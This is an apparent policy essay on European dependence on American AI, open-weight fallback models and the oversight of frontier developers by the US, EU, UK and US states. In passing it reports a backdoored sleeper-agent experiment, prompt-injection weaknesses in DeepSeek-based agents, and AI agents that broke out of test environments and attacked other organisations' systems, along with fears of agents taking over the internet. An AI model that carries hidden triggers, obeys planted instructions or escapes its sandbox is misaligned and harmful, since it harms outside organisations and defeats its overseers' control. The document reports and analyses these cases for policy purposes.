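Alberto Alemanno and Cecilia Rikap ask who has power over the technology, whatever country it comes from. Alemanno told IEP Bocconi that enthusiasts think Europe can stay in control only with its own frontier models, while others think it has already lost and should focus on using AI. He prefers a middle course of investing in European models as a long-term project, spreading the use of AI now, and cooperating with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea that have the same problem.

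He cares about dependence mostly because it makes European authorities afraid to enforce their own laws. He cites Brazil as a precedent for standing up to a large platform, saying its authorities suspended X for 24 hours. The 2024 suspension actually lasted over five weeks, until X complied with the Supreme Court's orders. That makes Brazil a better example than he suggests, although Brazilians could do without X more easily than European companies could do without Microsoft. According to Al Bayan, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has admitted that no alternative to Microsoft 365 currently offers the same functions.

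Rikap's argument would apply even if all the suppliers were European. She told the Green European Journal that the cloud is like a supermarket for digital technology, where customers rent software without getting the code. She also found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google produce around 90% of their research jointly with other organisations, which gives them influence over what universities study. A European cloud company that worked the same way would answer to European courts, but its customers would be just as locked in. She therefore wants a public decision about what the technology is for before governments pay for more of it.

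The Good Lobby (2026), the campaign group that Alemanno founded, is equally sceptical that computing power in Europe would make much difference. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Europe 2031: a response and call for open-ended inquiry* uses this point to criticise the scenario, arguing that American lobbyists already use Europe's technological weakness to push for deregulation. Faster permits and special zones for data centres could help those lobbyists.

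Democratic control is a good test of public spending, but it does little to help in an emergency. Competition cases take years, while a hospital that suddenly loses access to its AI model needs a replacement by the next day. Rikap's reasoning does favour software that users can inspect and copy, which would also help in an emergency because nobody can withdraw it.

### Keep buying American

Many European companies have already chosen to buy the best product available. This assumes that American suppliers will nearly always be there, because they earn too much in Europe to leave. On this view, replacing them would certainly be very expensive and would only prevent an interruption that is unlikely and would be short. The ECB estimates that slower adoption of AI would roughly halve the productivity gain it expects, which supports this argument.

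Estimates of the cost of replacing American technology vary widely. In 2025, the Chamber of Progress, an American trade group with large technology companies among its backers, put the cost of a complete European technology stack at more than €5 trillion. European proponents of the idea, known as EuroStack, had estimated about €300 billion over ten years. Both sides had an interest in their result, and the gap probably comes much more from what they counted than from prices. Copying everything American companies sell would cost trillions, while building alternatives for selected uses could cost hundreds of billions.

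The high estimate is a good argument against full replacement, which hardly anyone proposes, but a much weaker one against smaller measures, such as requiring ministries to keep their data in formats that other suppliers can read. It also leaves out the potential cost of staying with the current suppliers. The companies' commercial interest is real, but it didn't stop the June order, because the government issued it and the companies had to obey.

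### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model could protect customers from the next order at much lower cost. An organisation would keep a copy of the weights, test the model on its own work, adapt its prompts and reserve machines to run it, so that staff could switch to the copy if the American model became unavailable. A hospital in Lyon could do this with Mistral's Large 4 and four data-centre processors, which it could share with other hospitals.

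The hospital would keep its copy of the model whatever Washington decided, but the copy would gradually fall behind newer models. It also wouldn't come with the chips needed to run it. If thousands of organisations switched to their copies on the same day, they would need far more chips than Europe keeps idle, so even a modest fallback plan depends on having enough computing capacity nearby.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which raises security concerns. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A developer could therefore hide a trigger that buyers would struggle to find, but the experiment isn't evidence that any Chinese company has done so.

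Researchers have found more ordinary weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing body, reported that agents built on them were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. Two months later, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of baseline tests and 27% of tests where the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't claim this was intentional. Both organisations are American and could gain from distrust of Chinese models, but other researchers can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests.

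The risk depends on what the model is used for. A model that summarises notes on a machine without internet access can make mistakes or slant its answers on Chinese politics, but it cannot send the notes out. A model that writes software for a power grid could do much more harm, because flaws in its code might go unnoticed for years.

The political objection is that Europe would rely on Beijing's tolerance to protect itself from Washington. Chinese companies publish their weights because it suits them, and they could stop. Moonshot AI had not published the weights of its strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by late October. The American government excludes Chinese models from its own export programme, and it might also hesitate to give restricted models to a ministry that runs Chinese ones. Using Mistral would avoid these problems, but its model is somewhat weaker and Europe would depend on one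 company's future.

Europe 2031 describes how a sovereignty policy could make security worse. In 2027, criminals use a powerful open model to launch a wave of ransomware attacks, and the organisations that had switched to weaker European defences suffer most. The United States and China then ban open frontier models, which leaves Europe more dependent on closed American ones. The ransomware wave is a good argument against laws that allow only European AI, since such a law would stop a hospital from using the same open model as its attackers. The ban would threaten any fallback plan that relies on open models, though not the copies customers already had.

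### Three factual disagreements

Some measures make sense whichever strategy proves right. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* lists several, such as hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and integrating Europe's capital markets. Governments would also learn from testing fallback models. The main dispute is over the expensive measures, and it depends on three factual questions.

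The first disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. Europe 2031 expects the leading laboratories to speed up research with their own models, while Caudron thinks the benefits will come mostly from using AI widely. The faster AI advances, the further behind a given delay leaves a follower. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model four months behind trails by nearly 5 points. If progress doubled in speed, it would trail by more than 9. But Europe 2031 also forecasts that growth in the world's AI compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. If progress slowed with it, followers could catch up more easily.

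They also disagree about what a few months' lead in capability is worth. Accenture's figure suggests it is worth very little for most office tasks, while security experts pay a great deal for a model that finds a flaw before criminals do. Most of the current evidence comes from general benchmarks or from firms with a commercial interest. Companies could help settle the question by running the best American model and the best open one on the same work and publishing what the difference cost them.

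The likelihood of another cut-off is the hardest to judge, because there has been only one on this scale. A bank can still decide how much protection to buy. Suppose a tested fallback costs it €1 million a year and would save it €2 million for each day without its American model. The fallback would save €36 million in an interruption as long as the one in June, so it is worth buying if the chance of such an interruption is above about 3% a year.

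The 15% goal is harder to justify with the same reasoning. If a long cut-off had a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost the EU 2% of a year's output, or about €360 billion, the expected loss would be €18 billion a year. That is a small fraction of the €220 billion needed every year to renew the chips. Supporters of the goal therefore have to show either that customers would pay for most of the computing power or that Europe faces something much worse than an interruption, such as the permanent rationing in Europe 2031. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of that.

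## Who sets and checks safety rules for American models?

American companies still do most of the safety checks on their own frontier models. The US government tests some of these models with the companies' consent and keeps most of the results private. The European Commission can demand documents, order changes and impose fines, but by early December 2026 it had only asked questions. California has binding rules for the largest developers, and New York's start in January 2027.

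| Who checks | Can they compel a developer? | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|
| US government, under the June 2026 executive order | No | Officials and the developer |
| CAISI | No | CAISI, other US agencies and the developer |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No | The developer's managers and board |
| California | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | The public sees safety plans, and the state sees incident reports |
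| New York, from January 2027 | Yes, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | The public sees safety plans, and the state sees incident reports |
| European Commission | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of world turnover | The Commission; the public sees a summary of the training data |
| UK AISI | No | AISI and the developer, with some published reports |

### A voluntary preview in Washington

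President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a way for developers to show the government new models early. Officials measure a model's hacking ability with a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, then decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the two choose together. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

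The preview covers only hacking. A model that was poor at finding software flaws but good at helping someone make a pathogen would fall outside it. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a European customer could not use it to challenge a delay. Taking part is voluntary, though the June export order gave every developer a reason to worry about refusing.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the detailed framework. Days before the deadline, Hess (2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*) reported that it was still unclear how the reviews would work and which models they would cover. The White House met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in September,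 according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

That month, 28 advocacy groups, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that secrecy favours the largest laboratories, because the government shares the rules with them while smaller and open-source developers have to guess. The groups accept that national security may justify withholding some parts. This seems a reasonable compromise, since the government could publish its deadlines and procedure without revealing the test questions.

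### What CAISI does with the models

CAISI's agreements with developers predate the order. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

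CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the US standards agency and CAISI's parent body. Developers often provide a version with weakened safeguards or none, which lets testers learn how much help the model could give someone who got past its refusals. With the safeguards on, testers would mostly learn how often the model refuses a dangerous request.

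NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but none of the findings. CAISI does publish assessments of Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2, so a French bank can more easily find the US government's assessment of a Chinese model than its findings on an unreleased American one.

CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, also has a political job. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments among the center's tasks. European regulators therefore cannot treat it as neutral, because its duties include opposing some of their rules. That doesn't make its tests unreliable, and few other bodies have seen so many unreleased models.

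### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several of these companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and reached other organisations' computers. In the accord, they promise four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

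1. Staff monitor models during training and use, for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. The signatories don't promise to publish the audits or send them to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government will not appoint a common auditor or set a common test method.

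Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December to agree on dates. The companies are to hire an auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim for an independent committee of each company's board to meet by then to review compliance. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move away from the government scrutiny that Trump ordered in June. Trump's Super Intelligence Force of senior officials is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February.

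The promise of outside audits is still useful. A company that ignores a bad audit leaves a written record that its directors knew about the problem, which shareholders or prosecutors could later use. This is a weaker incentive than a fine, but it doesn't depend on the administration staying interested.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The office keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymous summaries. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours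 to report an incident.

These laws also benefit foreigners, because a German regulator can read a published safety plan as easily as a Californian can. Their penalties are small for large developers, however. A developer with $40 billion in annual sales would face at most $1 million for a violation in California, compared with up to $1.2 billion under the EU AI Act.

Illinois, by contrast, has banned employers since January 2026 from using AI that discriminates in hiring. The law mainly affects companies that use a model rather than those that build it.

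The federal government may override some state rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June on a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create a national framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. If Congress removed the state rules on frontier models and left only voluntary federal ones, European rules would become the main binding safety rules for American developers.

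### What the EU requires

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. The firm that supplies the Lyon hospital's summarising software, for example, should be able to find out where the model tends to fail.

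The EU places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, then reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties also apply to models with published weights. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

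Independent experts wrote a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show another way that they meet them. A year later, Meta and xAI both signed the White House accord, which carries no fines.

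Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can request documents, test a model and order the developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) treats as one of its main new powers. A company that earns a great deal in Europe could lose more from such a restriction than from the fine.

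### The first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents model developers, says he had found the office very cooperative until then. He takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their paperwork ready.

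The Commission had a difficult case from the start. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems during tests. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, complained that Europe's response to the July attack "has been silence", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* in Tech Policy Press.

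By October, the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safeguards, outside testing and monitoring. In early November, it asked them how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that developers sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This limits the use of reporting rules, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

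It isn't clear that the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. A Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, thinks the Act is unclear about how to treat incidents during development, according to VietnamPlus' *OpenAI và Anthropic phải giải trình về sự cố an ninh mạng*.

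The Commission's reading is reasonable, because the exemption exists to let researchers experiment without exposing the public, and an agent that attacks a real company is no longer a contained experiment. The companies can answer that the Act imposes duties on selling a model, and that an accident is not a sale. The Commission could avoid part of this argument if the escaped model, or a closely related one, was already on sale in Europe, because the developer would then have to assess its risks anyway.

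Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent them requests and was assessing the replies. A fine could take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under a draft procedure from October, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years. That would give the Commission more time to build a case, but a model can become obsolete within months.

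The Commission also needs people who understand frontier models as well as their developers do. The think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office can also call on a panel of 60 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

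The Digital Omnibus, a law that revises several EU digital rules, postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. These rules were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply in 2027 and 2028, as OPI, Greece's copyright office, notes. Lawfare points out that the delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

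The delay still matters for American models because companies build many high-risk systems on them. The AI Office can question OpenAI about a model, but until the rules apply, a national regulator has fewer ways under the AI Act to question a company that uses the model to sort job applications.

Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission had already opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act in January over such images from its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*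 (2026).

### Britain tests by consent

UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Developers give it access because its staff are good at finding problems and because a test by a respected government body reassures customers. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

A company can refuse or delay giving the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to its models. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety testing. Google had given AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Although DeepMind is based in London, AISI had no right to access the model before its release.

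AISI also needs the American government's consent. The June export order covered every foreign organisation, so for 18 days Anthropic could not let British testers use Fable 5, whose safeguards they had helped to test.

Some researchers prefer voluntary testing because they think engineers talk more openly to testers who can't fine them. That is plausible, and AISI saw frontier models earlier than the AI Office did. But AISI can't require a second test or stop a release, so its influence depends on developers choosing to fix the problems it finds.

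### Does the "Brussels effect" work on frontier models?

Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how EU rules spread to countries that never agreed to them. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to follow Europe's stricter rules everywhere than to make a separate European version. Foreign governments then sometimes copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already follow them and want domestic rivals to do the same.

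Bradford argues that this happens only under certain conditions:

- The market is large enough that companies won't leave it.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules protect something that can't move away, usually consumers. A bank can move a trading desk out of Europe, but it can't move its European customers.
- Making one version for the whole world is cheaper than making two.

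Europe has a large AI market whose customers won't relocate, and its rules are stricter than American federal ones, but its enforcement is still unproven. Whether it is cheaper for a developer to offer one version worldwide depends on the rule. Developers train one model for the whole world, so the tests for dangerous abilities that they run for the AI Office also protect users in Texas, as does better security for the model's weights. But developers can easily delay a feature in Europe or handle Europeans' data differently.

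Companies' behaviour so far mostly fits this distinction. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Before the service returned four weeks later, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. It also offered people a form to object to the use of their personal data, but only in Europe. The worldwide setting may be a case of the Brussels effect, though OpenAI also wanted to reassure business customers worried about leaks.

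Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU only in March 2025. Its April 2025 licence for the Llama 4 models gave no rights to companies based in the EU. In these cases, European rules changed what Europeans could get but had little effect on anyone else. Most of the disputes concerned personal data rather than dangerous abilities. Delays to the main frontier models seem to have become less common, and Anthropic released Fable 5 in Europe on the same day as in the United States.

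There is much less evidence that EU law has made models safer worldwide. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. The code of practice drew on what companies were already doing, so signatories may have had to change little. California now requires similar plans, which makes it hard to tell which government a company is trying to satisfy. The Act's main contribution may be to make these practices harder to abandon. This will be tested when a company wants to drop an expensive safeguard and the AI Office objects.

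### Can Brussels examine a model it does not host?

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for access to a model over the internet or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. AI Office staff could therefore send thousands of test questions to a model running on Anthropic's servers in America. They would not need the weights for most tests of dangerous abilities, but they would need the developer to switch off the safeguards, as companies do for CAISI.

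The negotiations over Mythos are an imperfect test of how well the AI Office works in practice. The June export order took away the access that the EU had spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic. But the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act during those talks, and ENISA, one of the bodies due to get access, protects computer networks and does not supervise developers.

The Commission's position is better now because Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, which Anthropic sells throughout Europe. If Anthropic argued that Mythos 5 wasn't on the European market, the Commission could ask to test Fable 5 without its safeguards, which would be nearly the same as testing Mythos 5. Refusing access can itself lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

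If Washington imposed the June restrictions again, AI Office staff would be "foreign persons". Anthropic would risk criminal penalties in the US if it gave them access without a licence, and a fine in the EU if it didn't. It would almost certainly obey Washington. The Commission could then ban the model from the EU, but that would achieve nothing if the order already stopped Europeans from using it.

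The Commission could try appointing independent American experts to run the tests, since the Act lets it use outsiders and the June order did not restrict Americans. The experts might still need permission to send Brussels any results that included code for a working attack. The Commission can therefore examine a model on a server in Virginia only while the US government lets the developer cooperate.

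### Technical standards and company rules

Laws such as the AI Act require a developer to test a model properly, and technical standards define proper testing in enough detail for an auditor to check. International standards come mainly from two bodies in Geneva, ISO and the IEC, and European ones from CEN and CENELEC. National delegations send experts to write the drafts, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. Large companies can afford to send more people. In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the European committee on AI and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies.

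The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. The first draft did not reach public consultation until October 2025. The Omnibus proposal linked the delay of the high-risk rules to the missing standards, because companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing what regulators would accept. For frontier models, the code of practice serves in place of a European standard until one exists.

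The United States also wants to shape international standards. CAISI's official duties include ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". If other countries adopted American test methods, American companies would need to test each model only once, which would save money and could make results easier to compare. But European regulators would then depend on American judgements about which dangers to test for. In Dublin in October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for flexible international standards that become stricter as the risk grows and borrow practices from nuclear and biological safety, VietnamPlus reported.

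Developers mostly follow their own rules. A typical safety framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company tests every new model against the thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company must add protections before it releases the model or, in some frameworks, before it continues development.

The companies' safety frameworks contain more technical detail than any law, and the people who write them know the models best. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be rational for a company that expects to lose customers to a less careful competitor. If several companies adopted the same clause, however, one company's weaker safeguards could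 lead the others to weaken theirs.

The White House accord leaves this arrangement largely in place, because the signatories will develop common standards among themselves. Outside auditors could still catch a company breaking its own rules. An accountant checks a company's books against rules the company did not write, and investors can compare the results across firms, but AI auditors will have no such common rules at first. On the December timetable, they may also start work a month before the companies' minimum standards are due.

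## Does concentration make frontier AI safer or more dangerous?

Events in 2026 partly support both answers. Four rival American laboratories agreed within a day that AI was advancing too fast, and two of them later held back work on new models, but the four do not seem to have agreed on a joint limit by the end of November. The US government showed that it could stop an American model within hours, but it rejected calls to slow development. Concentration probably makes dangerous models easier to guard, but it also leaves people outside the United States with little power to find out about accidents or do anything about them. Nobody can yet show whether having more frontier developers would have led to more accidents or fewer.

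### The two arguments, step by step

People who think concentration makes AI safer reason roughly as follows:

1. A few companies can agree on limits more easily than dozens can.
2. Nearly all of them are American, so one government can make the limits binding.
3. Few companies hold the weights of the most dangerous models, so thieves have fewer places to steal them from.
4. A new national champion would give the others one more rival to outrun, so governments that care about safety shouldn't create one.

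The opposite argument starts from the same facts:

1. A few companies of similar strength race each other hard, because a small lead is worth a great deal.
2. The government that oversees them also wants to win, so it may drop its rules, and no other government can fully replace them.
3. Outsiders learn only what the companies or Washington choose to disclose, so mistakes can go uncorrected.
4. Everyone relies on the same few models, so one failure reaches them all.

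Both can be partly right, because they concern different kinds of accident. Suppose each developer runs a 5% risk every year that somebody steals its weights, and that one stolen model is enough to cause a disaster. With one developer the yearly risk is 5%, with three it is 14% and with ten it is 40%. Now suppose that the 5% is the risk of a fault that puts a model out of service. With one supplier, every hospital has a 5% chance of losing its AI at the same moment. With ten suppliers whose faults are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion. (Real faults would be more closely related than that, since developers train on similar data and mostly use the same chips.)

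The point about theft is the strongest argument for concentration, but it has two weaknesses. First, even one company's models are hard to guard. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems this year, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Second, the protection lasts only months, because open-weight models catch up. Keeping a dangerous ability inside three companies therefore gives time to prepare defences, but probably not much else.

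### Did the leading companies agree to slow down?

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that, over the summer, AI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their tasks. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two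 of safety work before models became that capable could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, including China's.

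The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk agreed, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said he expected research to continue at the same speed, with companies withholding new abilities from the public. That would not limit recursive self-improvement, since a company could still use its unreleased models to build better ones, and it would leave foreign customers further behind.

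Competition law makes it harder for AI companies to agree to slow down, because an agreement between rivals to develop products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel. Amodei wants a narrow American waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the EU has no equivalent, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. The EU's only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. EU competition law applies to agreements that affect European customers, so the companies would have to judge for themselves whether a joint limit was legal there. Having few companies makes a safety agreement easier to reach, but it also makes it easier for them to collude on prices, so regulators have good reason to be careful.

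What followed was two separate delays:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it held back | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Pre-training of its next model |
| When | From September; outsiders don't know whether it has ended | From November to January, and longer if necessary |
| Why | Safety and security work after several breaches | To protect the weights and improve the model's alignment; no incident prompted it |
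| What continued | Releases of frontier models | Smaller-scale research and releases of frontier models |

Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, but its six-week training delay was still a sacrifice. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led OpenAI by three months, the delay would use up half of that lead.

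The companies could wait longer without falling behind if they all waited. American models lead Chinese ones by an average of seven months, so if every American developer delayed by six weeks, the lead would still be about five and a half months, even if Chinese companies did not slow down. This is an advantage of having the frontier in one country, but the companies have not coordinated such a delay.

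On 30 November, both companies published proposals for shared rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and for proof of adequate safeguards before a model passes each new threshold. In it, OpenAI admits that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. This strongly suggests that the laboratories had not yet agreed on both a limit and a way to check it.

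OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI did not name anyone to enforce the limits.

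*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier academic paper, sets out a scheme in which a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model stops the relevant work and notifies other developers, who stop similar work until they have safeguards. The scheme needs an agreed test, a duty to notify and someone to check. The laboratories have started only on the checking, through embedded evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, a critic who welcomed the commitment, thinks that even this has fallen short, because the laboratories have not given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

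Having only a few companies made it easier for them to talk and to match one another's promises, but the evidence doesn't show that a small group can hold its members to those promises. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* offers a discouraging precedent. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners, and having a single main rival did not make Boeing careful.

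### One government in charge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) no longer relies on goodwill and outlines an American law for frontier companies built on five principles. Companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block dangerous ones. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successor for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators would also stop companies from passing set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic has begun with its own experimental 14-day wait, which is far shorter than the one Amodei wants for all frontier companies.

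The plan shows why concentration appeals to people who worry about safety. One law in one country would cover almost every frontier developer. If the leading laboratories were spread across ten countries, regulating them would take ten laws or a treaty, and one careless government could undermine either.

The June export order proved that Washington has this kind of power, but the administration has not wanted to use it to slow development. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal because he believes whoever wins in AI wins. The White House accord on safety controls that followed is voluntary.

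Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some want to go much further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A president could veto it. The world's main safety rules could become much stricter or disappear after one US election in which Europeans, Canadians and Japanese can't vote.

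Some designs for regulation depend more on good government than others do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours incentives based on how risky a company's work is, which would reward companies for choosing safer methods. The group admits that somebody has to judge the risk, so an incompetent or hostile government could do more harm under this system than under cruder limits. Europeans saw a version of that problem in the June order.

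### The Australian health portal

An OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website shows most clearly how a failure at an American laboratory can reach people abroad.

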